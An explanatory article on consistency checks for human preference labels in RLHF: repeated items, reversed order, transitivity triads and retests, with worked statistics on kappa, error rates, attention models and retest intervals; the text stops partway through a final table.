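# Consistency checks in human labeling for AI training: repeated items, reversed order, transitivity triads and retests

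## What preference labels assume and what a consistency check tests

Companies that develop chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare the chatbots' outputs. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better, and sometimes by how much. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, and then adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

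A consistency check compares answers from the same rater. The people running the labeling show an item twice, ask again weeks later, swap the order of the two outputs, or ask for all three comparisons among three outputs, then look for answers that conflict. The main attraction of these checks is that they don't need an answer key, but the lack of one also makes their results hard to interpret.

### From the rater's screen to the reward model

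*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A rater sees a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, each from a different language model. The rater picks one of six positions, from −3 (reply 1 is much better) to +3 (reply 2 is much better), with no zero, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Raters can also click a button for "neither response is valid". Three to five raters judge each item independently. NVIDIA keeps the three labels closest together and discards the item if they are more than two points apart. Otherwise, it averages the three labels and rounds the result. NVIDIA keeps items that round to zero in the public data but does not train the reward model on them.

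Much of what the rater did is lost by this stage, often including the strength of the preference. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a binary signal for training. He also points out that the chosen output only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

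What remains is a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one. The reward model learns from these through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of output A. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt leaves the probabilities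 unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each output has one score for a given prompt, whatever the rater compares it with, and that choices vary randomly around the difference in scores. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can occur by chance, but those three results can't all have probabilities above 50%. The model also predicts some inconsistency. A rater who chooses A with probability $p$, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 61% for outputs one point apart and 79% for outputs two points apart. So a rater who reverses four in ten of the close calls may still fit the model.

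The formula does not specify whether the variation in choices comes from one rater or several. Developers usually pool labels from many raters, and pooled labels can form a cycle even when no individual's labels do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters. One ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score. A cycle in pooled data is therefore not evidence that any rater was inconsistent, so a consistency check has to test each rater's labels separately.

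### The axioms behind a single score

Why expect one person's preferences to fit on a single scale at all? The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If someone's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Three of the axioms matter here. (The fourth, continuity, rules out outcomes infinitely better than others, and preference labels hardly bear on it.)

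*Completeness* requires that for any two outputs, the rater judges one better or both equally good. A rater who cannot compare them does not meet this requirement. For example, if a user's father has just died and one reply consoles the user while another lists the paperwork, a rater may find neither better without finding them equal. If a typo in the consoling reply is then fixed, a rater who found the two equal should lean towards that reply, while a rater who could not compare them still cannot. On a scale without a tie option, a rater who cannot compare the replies still produces a label, which cannot be told apart from any other.

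*Transitivity* requires that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the intuition that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. Yet a rater comparing three explanations of a tax rule might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is half as long. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles arise this way, when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

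*Independence* says that mixing the same third option into both sides should leave a preference alone:

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C \qquad (0 < p \le 1)$$

Suppose a rater prefers reply A to reply B, then compares two chatbots that each toss a coin. On tails, both give reply C. On heads, one gives A and the other gives B. Under the independence axiom, the rater should favour the chatbot that might give A, whatever C is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likens the axiom to cancelling a common term in algebra. Ordinary labeling cannot reveal violations because raters compare two finished outputs rather than chances of getting them. The axiom matters later, when developers train the chatbot to maximise its average score over the outputs it might produce, which treats the scores as utilities.

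In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. He is summarizing rather than reporting measurements, and how often each failure occurs is an empirical question. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes a milder view, treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process rather than a claim that human values are literally a single number.

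The theorem has one more requirement, which is not among the axioms because the notation already assumes it. The theorem treats "A or B?" as one question, so a rater's answer should not depend on which output is on the left, how the question is worded or when it is asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build their diagnostics on the idea that a genuine preference should stay the same across equivalent ways of asking. Most consistency checks in use test this requirement. Of the common ones, only the triad (all three comparisons among three outputs) tests an axiom.

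### Checking without an answer key

An alternative is to test raters on items with known answers. An attention check uses an item so easy that only someone who is not reading gets it wrong. Such checks identify inattentive raters but give little information about the hard items. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items reliably.

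Hard items may have no right answer to test against. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two datasets and found that raters chose opposite sides in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where every rater had only a slight preference or none. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the outputs were a cause in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or a prompt with more than one sensible reading.

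This is good evidence against treating the minority label as a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the items and collected no new labels, so they could not show that each rater would have made the same choice again. Two raters with different tastes in length can produce the same pair of labels as two raters who choose more or less at random. Between-rater agreement, the share of items on which two different raters give the same label, cannot distinguish these cases, but self-agreement, the share of repeated items on which one rater gives the same label both times, can help distinguish them.

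Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose reading self-agreement and between-rater agreement together. High self-agreement with low between-rater agreement suggests that raters hold different but stable views. If both are low, the items are ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. If both are high, the task is straightforward. Low self-agreement with high between-rater agreement should be rare, since raters who contradict themselves are unlikely to agree with one another except by chance. The scheme is sensible, but in Abercrombie and colleagues' own retest experiment it did not match experts' judgments of which items were subjective and which were ambiguous.

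Whether agreement between raters is the right target depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that testing raters against the designers' own answers makes sense when raters stand in for the designers, and that measuring agreement between raters makes sense when there is some standard to converge on. Neither measure is appropriate when raters represent a population with mixed views. Repeating an item assumes much less, only that the rater has a view that stays the same when they are asked again.

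A rater can pass a consistency check and still give bad labels. One who always picks the longer reply will pass every repeat. So will one who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the designers meant something closer to "supportive", a case that Ghafouri and colleagues concede consistency checks cannot detect. Consistency checks address reliability, which measurement theory distinguishes from validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws this standard distinction, in which reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated and validity is whether it is correct.

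### Agreement beyond chance

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret, because two sets of coin tosses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs of outputs and later labels the same 100 again:

| | Second label: A | Second label: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label: A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First label: B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

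The labels match on 45 + 30 = 75 items, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. If the two rounds had nothing to do with each other, but the rater still chose A 60% of the time in one and 55% in the other, they would match at a rate of $p_e = 0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.51$. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the rater actually covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

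If the four counts are instead 72, 13, 12 and 3, observed agreement is still 75%, but the rater chooses A about 85% of the time in both rounds. Chance alone would then produce 74% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.05. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one rater accepted all 200 pairs in a set and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was exactly 0 because agreement on the common answer doesn't show whether raters agree on the exceptions. A simple remedy in pairwise labeling is to assign the names A and B at random. Each is then chosen about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one.

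For labels with a strength, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a difference between −3 and +3 far more than one between −1 and +1. Its value depends partly on whether the labels were filtered first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted between-rater kappa of 0.89 for the NVIDIA collection, computed after they had removed outlying labels and the most divisive items. Zhang and colleagues, who kept the disagreements in, got 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. These are different collections, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap.

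### Slips, weak preferences and axiom violations

When a rater does give two answers that conflict, there are broadly three explanations.

The rater may have misread a reply, clicked the wrong button or got tired. In that case, the rater has a stable preference, but the label doesn't match it. The error rate, ε, is the probability of such a mismatch in a single label.

A rater's preference may also be weak, or may not have existed before someone asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people judging replies to their own ChatGPT queries, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They chose the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) they had first labeled "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) they had labeled "slightly better". With so few cases the gap could be chance, but Bradley–Terry predicts a gap in this direction, and the researchers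 then used only the "much better" labels for their reward model. Indecision may also show while the rater is reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, whereas rereading was associated with agreement.

In the extreme case, a rater has no preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They interpret this as the absence of any preference, which seems right, although carelessness would produce the same inconsistency. However, they do not want to discard all unstable responses. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and training on it can be defensible.

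The remaining possibility is a stable preference that breaks an axiom. The rater with the three tax explanations might give the same cyclic answers every time. This rater would score 100% on repeat items but fail the triad, and more labels would only confirm the cycle. Random slips average out over many labels, and Bradley–Terry can represent weak preferences as probabilities near one half, but it cannot represent a cycle. When fitted to one, it gives the three outputs equal scores, so the reward model represents three firm preferences as indifference. A single pair of conflicting answers is not enough to tell which explanation applies. Separating slips from real violations requires repeated answers to the same comparisons.

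### How often researchers report self-agreement

Computational linguistics papers very rarely report self-agreement, meaning how often a rater gives the same item the same label twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported it. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation, where people judge the quality of translations. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the time between the two labels. The papers that gave a reason for collecting repeat labels usually cited quality control, and none treated a rater's inconsistency as informative in its own right.

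The share (about 0.07%) somewhat overstates the neglect, since many papers in the archive involve no human labels. The search also predates ChatGPT and most of the large preference collections, but there is little sign that habits have changed since. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with labeling experience in late 2025 and found that very few had measured self-agreement. When the idea was raised, one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Often the data would not allow self-agreement to be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two collections they analysed because the same rater had scored similar prompts more than once, and they note that the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice.

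## Repeated items: how duplicates are placed, scored and counted

Collecting repeat labels takes little extra work. The designers of a labeling task draw n items at random from the N that a rater will judge and insert them again further down the queue, out of sight of the first showing. After the rater has given all N + n labels, the designers count how many of the n pairs match.

### Choosing the repeats and scoring a match

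The draw needs to be random because the agreement rate depends heavily on which items are repeated. Raters will look far more consistent if the repeats are all clear-cut items than if they are all close calls. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want a robot to take in a given scene, repeats a fixed set of 20 scenarios, sampled at random from 1,800. A fixed set makes raters easier to compare because they all face repeats of the same difficulty, but an unusually easy or hard set distorts everyone's result in the same direction.

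Designers also have to decide what counts as a match, which is obvious with two options but not with a strength scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts a match when the rater prefers the same reply both times, however strongly. On NVIDIA's six-position scale, this rule would make a move from −1 to +1 a mismatch, although the two positions are neighbours, and a move from +1 to +3 a match. The rule is sensible if the reward model will use only the direction of the preference. *RobotEQ 3.0* lets people choose several actions per scene, so it scores agreement on each action separately. This gives more than 20 comparisons, though those within one scene are unlikely to be independent.

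On a continuous scale, almost nobody gives an item exactly the same score twice. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) therefore compares score changes on repeated items with score changes on damaged ones. About a fifth of each 100-item task consists of controls, some of them exact repeats and others deliberately damaged copies of translations that the rater also scores. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test then checks whether the rater's scores change by different amounts on the two kinds of pair. An eight-point shift between repeats means little by itself, but it is a bad sign if the same rater takes only eight points off for a damaged translation. The design also catches a rater who gives everything 70 out of 100, who would pass a check that used only repeats.

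### From mismatches to an error rate

Suppose a rater firmly prefers A to B, and each label departs from that preference with probability ε, independently of the other label. The two labels differ if the first is a slip and the second is not, which has probability ε(1−ε), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

$$P(\text{labels differ}) = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

An error rate of 5% produces 9.5% mismatches, 10% produces 18%, and 20% produces 32%. When ε is small, the mismatch rate is nearly twice the error rate, because either label can be the wrong one. Solving for ε converts an observed mismatch rate *d* back into an error rate:

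$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If ε solves the equation, so does 1−ε. A rater who gets nine labels in ten wrong contradicts themselves exactly as often as one who gets one in ten wrong, and analysts assume the lower error rate. No value of ε produces more than 50% mismatches, so a higher rate must come from chance or from a rater who deliberately switches.

The formula doesn't detect errors that a rater repeats. A rater who takes a sarcastic reply as sincere will probably do so again, and the two wrong labels will match. A rater who always clicks the left-hand reply has perfect self-agreement if the repeat keeps both replies in their original positions.

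The formula also assumes the same ε for every item. When ε varies, the estimate is too low, as it is with the previous problem. For example, if a rater never slips on half the items and slips 20% of the time on the other half, the average error rate is 10%, but the mismatch rate is 16%, which converts to an ε of 8.8%.

A more basic difficulty is that a mismatch may reflect the lack of a firm preference rather than a slip. If a rater with no firm preference chooses A with probability *p* each time, the two labels differ with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which is the formula for slips with 1−*p* in place of ε. A rater who firmly prefers A but slips one time in ten and a rater who leans towards A and chooses it nine times in ten will both change their answer on 18% of repeats. Showing the item a hundred times wouldn't tell them apart, since both would choose A about ninety times.

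The difference matters for training because Bradley–Terry converts a 90% choice rate into a score gap of 2.2 in both cases. That gap is right for the rater who leans towards A, but it may be far too small for the rater who slips, who would choose A 90% of the time however much better it was. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such models also fail to distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

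The match count alone can't separate careless slips from weak preferences. Slips should affect clear and close items about equally, while weak preferences should produce changes mainly on close ones, as in the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Timing may also help, since a changed answer from someone who rushed looks more like a slip than one from someone who read slowly both times. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a toolkit for crowdsourced labeling of dialogue systems, can repeat an item within a task and records how long each rater spends on the task.

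### Separating inattention from wavering

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a model with two separate sources of mismatch. A rater pays attention to an item with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Attentive raters can still change their minds, and their two labels differ with probability δ/2. (The 2 is there because δ is the chance that an attentive rater ends up guessing, and a guess contradicts the other label half the time.) Coin-tossing produces matches half the time, so

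$$P(\text{labels match}) = \eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

A rater who never pays attention gives the same answer to a repeated item 50% of the time, and one who always pays attention and never wavers does so every time. With δ at 0.1, a rater who pays attention to every item repeats their answer 95% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of items does so 86% of the time.

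The agreement rate depends only on the product η(1−δ), so we can't estimate η and δ separately from it. Agreement of 86% fits a rater who attends to 80% of items and has a δ of 0.1, but it fits a rater who attends to every item and has a δ of 0.28 equally well. The first rater needs a warning, while the second has done nothing wrong and may just have received a batch of close calls. More repeats would give a more precise estimate of the product but still wouldn't separate η from δ.

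Liu and colleagues estimate η by treating δ as known. They argue that δ should be small for an attentive rater, set it to 0.02 in their main payment simulations, and try values up to 0.20 as a check. These values look optimistic for preference labels. If an attentive rater chooses A with probability *p* on each showing, the mismatch rate of 2*p*(1−*p*) corresponds to δ = 4*p*(1−*p*). A δ of 0.02 requires the rater to choose the same option on 99.5% of showings, and even a δ of 0.1 requires 97%. A rater who chooses A three times out of four has a δ of 0.75.

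Another assumption is that attention is all or nothing across the two showings. This is plausible for a rater who skims every long item, since the same items will lose their attention twice. But a tired or distracted rater may attend to one showing and miss the other. If attention varies independently between showings, both labels are attentive with probability η², and in every other case at least one is a coin toss:

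$$P(\text{labels match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta^2(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With η at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, agreement is now 79% instead of 86%. For the same δ, observed agreement of 86% now implies attention to 89% of items instead of 80%, so the original formula would underestimate how often a rater with intermittent attention is paying attention.

### How many repeats a rater needs

Suppose a company wants to distinguish a rater who always pays attention from one who attends to 80% of items. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging the attentive rater and wants an 80% chance of catching the other (its statistical power). With δ at 0.1, the company has to tell 95% agreement from 86%, and the usual normal approximation gives about 52 repeats per rater. The number depends strongly on δ:

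| δ | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Repeats needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 52 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 104 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 74% | 293 |

The approximation is a little generous, because mismatches come in whole numbers. An exact calculation for δ = 0.1 gives 64 repeats, with raters flagged at seven or more mismatches. An attentive rater would have about three mismatches on average, and the other rater about nine. If attention varies independently between showings, the gap in agreement is wider and 25 repeats are enough.

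Smaller lapses take many more repeats to detect. Telling full attention from 90% attention takes about 180 repeats at the same δ, because halving the gap in agreement multiplies the required sample by three to four. The last row of the table may be closer to real preference labeling than the first. The 68% agreement that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days would imply a δ of 0.64 even if every participant had paid full attention.

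With only 20 binary repeats and δ again at 0.1, a rule that flags four or more mismatches would catch just 30% of raters who attend to 80% of items. Twenty repeats from each of a hundred raters would still give a precise average for the group. A short set of repeats can therefore work well for assessing a labeling project as a whole, while giving little information about any one rater.

### Repeats compared with an expert audit

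The more common way to check a rater is to have an expert judge a sample of the same items. This works badly for close calls. Let *p* be the probability that a careful rater drawn from the population prefers A, and let *q* be the expert's probability of preferring A. Liu and colleagues show that a rater with attention η agrees with the expert with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

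If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, agreement is 82% with full attention and 75.6% with 80% attention, and telling the two apart takes about 240 items at the error rates used above. If both are 0.6, agreement is 52% and 51.6%, and telling them apart takes about 96,000 items. If both are 0.5, no sample is large enough, because a careful rater's label is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, in which two replies are both competent short histories of the bed. A careful rater could choose either, so an expert's disagreement doesn't show whether the rater was paying attention. But a rater who prefers the second history will presumably prefer it again an hour later. Repeating items works better than comparing the rater with an expert whenever 1−δ is larger than the average of 4(*p*−½)(*q*−½), the corresponding factor for the expert.

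Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater for the PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. A fourth dataset, Skywork, would require far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks every week, the expert would redo 10% to 50% of the rater's work. Liu and colleagues remark that a company that could afford this might as well hire experts to do the labeling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

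The range of 100 to 500 is too low in one respect. It comes from a lower bound on the errors of any possible test, even one that knows the true preference probabilities, so a real audit would need more. The range is also based on the sum of the two error probabilities, which is a different target from the one in the table above, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable.

No rater in the paper labeled anything twice. For the self-consistency results, Liu and colleagues simulated 10,000 raters at each setting, drawing matches and mismatches from their own formula with a δ they chose. The simulations show what follows if the formula is right and δ is small, but they can't show whether either is true of people.

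The audit estimates use real datasets, but most of the preference probabilities don't come from people. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they come from reward models, which Liu and colleagues calibrated so that a predicted 70% corresponds to about 70% of the recorded choices. UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4 scores, and only HelpSteer's come from human ratings, averaged over five attributes. A calibrated reward model gives probabilities near 50% when people are divided, but also when it fails to distinguish good replies from bad ones. PKU-SafeRLHF's probabilities cluster around 50%, and some of those comparisons may be easy for an expert, so the paper may overstate the cost of an audit.

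The case for repeats also depends on whether a close item divides raters from each other or leaves each rater undecided. Liu and colleagues treat *p* as the division of opinion across a population, so an item can split raters evenly while each is sure of their own answer. Repeats are clearly the better check in that situation. But an item that splits a population often leaves individuals undecided too, and then δ rises along with the difficulty of the audit. At a δ of 0.4, the 293 repeats in the table are at least as large a sample as many of the audits they were meant to replace.

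### Memory and recognition

All these formulas assume that the second label is a fresh judgment. A rater who remembers the first answer can repeat it, which raises agreement without showing that the preference is stable. Survey researchers worry about this too when they repeat questions, and there is psychological evidence that many people try to be consistent with what they said before.

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested this on 115 current and former students in Barcelona. Early in a survey, participants rated from 0 to 10 how easy they found it to deal with important problems in life. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they saw the question again, said whether they remembered their answer, and tried to reproduce it. Overall, 60% reproduced it correctly, including 66% of those who said they remembered and 49% of those who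 said they didn't. The latter 49% presumably had a stable opinion or guessed well. Schwarz and colleagues take the 17-percentage-point difference as the effect of memory.

That estimate is rough. With about 76 people in one group and 39 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 36 points. Participants were also trying to recall their answers, which raters normally aren't, so the result is closer to an upper limit on memory's effect than to its usual effect. If 17% of second labels were copies of the first, a true agreement rate of 86% would appear as 88%, and 95% as 96%. The distortion is modest, but it narrows the gap between the two rates, which the check has to detect.

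Waiting a little longer within the session did not seem to help people forget. Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in correct answers between 11 and 29 minutes, and a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory made no detectable difference. However, in an earlier Dutch study that they partly replicated, van Meurs and Saris predicted that memory effects would disappear after 24 minutes if the questions in between covered similar topics, and after 80 minutes if they didn't. Labeling sessions consist of many similar judgments, which should help raters forget. But van Meurs and Saris also found that people remembered extreme answers better, and a rater may likewise remember calling a reply "much better".

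A rater may also forget which reply they chose but still notice that the question about the bed has come back. They then know that someone is checking them and may read more carefully than usual, which would make the second label unrepresentative of their ordinary work. Payment can make this worse if a company pays according to the agreement rate, as Liu and colleagues propose, because raters then have a reason to look out for duplicates and keep notes.

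Designers can make it harder for raters to recognize a repeat. In the translation checks, at least forty other items separated the two showings, and raters could not go back to earlier answers. Choosing repeats with ordinary prompts would also help, but the repeats would no longer be a random sample. Swapping the two replies makes the duplicate less obvious, but a changed answer might then come from position bias, a tendency to choose a reply because of where it appears. Showing the repeat on another day weakens memory further, but gives the rater's preference time to change.

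How much it matters that raters remember their earlier answers depends on the purpose of the check. Someone who clicked without reading has little to remember, so memory may raise agreement mostly among attentive raters. That would make inattentive raters easier to spot, but also make everyone else's preferences look more stable than they are.

### The cost in extra labels

For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, 64 repeats add 6.4% to the work. They are paid at the ordinary rate and don't require an expert. The company may not need 64 repeats every week if it can combine several weeks' results, but it would then take longer to detect a recent drop in a rater's attention.

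However, the number of repeats needed to judge one rater stays the same even when that rater labels few items, and many raters label very few. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgments from 87 participants in its main collection, or about nine each. Anyone would notice 64 repeats of nine items, so a designer can estimate self-agreement for a group like this but not for its individual members.

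## Asking again after days or weeks: measured rates of self-agreement

In a retest, raters label the same items again after days or weeks. They are less likely to remember their first answers than within a single session, but they have also had time to change their minds, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error.

Forgetting and changes of mind both lower agreement, and a single retest can't separate them. Suppose a rater copies a remembered answer with probability *m* and otherwise judges the item afresh. The rater's preference has reversed since the first label with probability *c*, and slips alone would produce mismatches at rate *d*. Then

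$$P(\text{labels match}) = m + (1-m)\big[(1-c)(1-d) + c\,d\big].$$

The *cd* term is needed because a slip can hide a change of mind. With an error rate of 10%, *d* is 18%. If the rater copies 17% of their earlier answers, roughly what Schwarz and colleagues estimated for survey questions repeated within 20 minutes, agreement is 85%. Once the rater has forgotten those answers, it falls to 82%. If the rater has also changed their mind about 5% of the items, it falls to 79%. Half of the drop from 85% to 79% is due to forgetting, but no one could tell that from those two figures alone.

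### How long to wait

Most of the evidence on how the retest interval affects self-agreement comes from two studies, neither about preferences. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), people marked which words in a Chinese sentence correspond to which words in its English translation. Self-agreement in the pilot was above 90%. Abercrombie and colleagues, in their review of the field, report that Li's team compared intervals of one week, two weeks and one month, and that consistency fell steadily as the interval grew.

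Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate words and short phrases from negative to positive on a nine-point scale. They repeated 180 of the terms after anything from a few minutes to a few days. A worker's two ratings of a term differed 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps. But the ratings that changed moved by only 1.27 points on average, so at least 73% of them moved by a single point, and at most a tenth of all repeated ratings moved by two points or more.

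*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) cites both studies as the reason for waiting two weeks before a retest of hate-speech labels. The later four-task retest by Abercrombie and colleagues uses the same interval, and two weeks has become something of a convention in this small literature. In most of the papers in the review that reported self-agreement and gave enough detail to work out the interval, both labels were collected in the same session, although in a few the gap was as long as a year.

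There is little evidence for an interval of two weeks in particular. Kiritchenko and Mohammad stopped after a few days, and Li and colleagues apparently found agreement still falling between two weeks and a month. In the hate-speech retest, raters came back after two to eight weeks, and those who came back later were no less consistent, but there were only 22 raters and they were not assigned to different intervals.

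Word alignment also has complicated rules, so the continued decline in self-agreement may reflect raters forgetting them. Choosing a preferred reply involves fewer rules. If raters forget their answers within hours, as some survey research suggests, a retest after three days would remove most of the memory effect and leave less time for real changes of mind than a longer interval would. No study seems to have compared retest intervals for preference labels.

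### Retests of ordinary labeling tasks

For the hate-speech retest, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. Of the 28 who completed both rounds, 22 passed every attention check. On average, these 22 gave a text the same label in both rounds 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Experts working under closer supervision had reached a kappa of 0.89 on a similar task.

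In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the other language. Agreement was slightly higher for these texts (76.9%) than for those that stayed in the same language (72.3%), so translation doesn't explain the low overall figure. The researchers had expected the change to reduce agreement, because people sometimes make different moral judgments in a second language and find its insults milder.

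Individual raters' self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The 20% is odd, because tossing a coin for each of 96 texts would give about 50% and would almost never give a figure as low as 20%. The rater may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the most blatant texts hateful in the other. A rater who did this would still have passed the attention checks, which were all clear-cut examples of hate speech. A mix-up in the data is also possible. Without this rater, the average would be about 77%.

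The four-task retest used 50 items from each of four existing datasets. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it (entailment), and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora). Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. The table gives the average for each kind of agreement and the gap between them in percentage points.

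| Task | Between-rater agreement | Self-agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

The overall figure is almost identical to the hate-speech result, partly by coincidence. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and a random sample would probably have produced higher agreement. The hate-speech texts, by contrast, made up nearly all of an existing test set.

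Self-agreement also varied much less between raters this time, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each rater labeled 200 items, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. A company that removed the least consistent raters from this group would therefore be choosing partly at random. The inconsistency came mostly from the items, or from how all the raters approached them.

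### How much disagreement is stable

Comparing self-agreement with between-rater agreement shows how much raters really differ from one another. For a given item with two possible labels, let $p_i$ be the probability that rater *i* chooses the first. If these probabilities stay the same between rounds, then on average

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{between-rater agreement} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

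If every rater has the same probability of choosing a label, the variance is zero, and raters agree with each other exactly as often as they agree with themselves. If each rater is certain but they are split evenly, self-agreement is 100% and between-rater agreement is 50%. (With three labels, the gap is the sum of the variances for each label.)

In the hate-speech data, two different raters disagreed on 35.8% of texts, and the same rater disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.5%. About 70% of the disagreement between raters would therefore remain if one person had supplied both labels, which is a reason for caution in treating disagreement as a measure of differences in people's values. This comparison may understate stable differences between raters, though, because self-agreement also falls when raters change their minds between rounds.

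Raters tended to change their own labels on the same texts where they disagreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.62 between self-agreement and agreement among raters. This weakens the case for using repeat items instead of an expert audit.

Entailment has the largest gap in the table, although researchers usually treat it as an objective task. Raters seem to have had their own fairly steady ideas of when one sentence follows from another, whereas Abercrombie and colleagues had expected stable personal differences in judgments of offence and sentiment. Raters' ideas of what makes a reply "helpful" could easily be just as personal and steady.

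Their scheme for reading the two measures together, which they call the reliability-stability matrix, divided the 200 items as follows:

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Varied but stable views (14.5%) | Straightforward (40.0%) |
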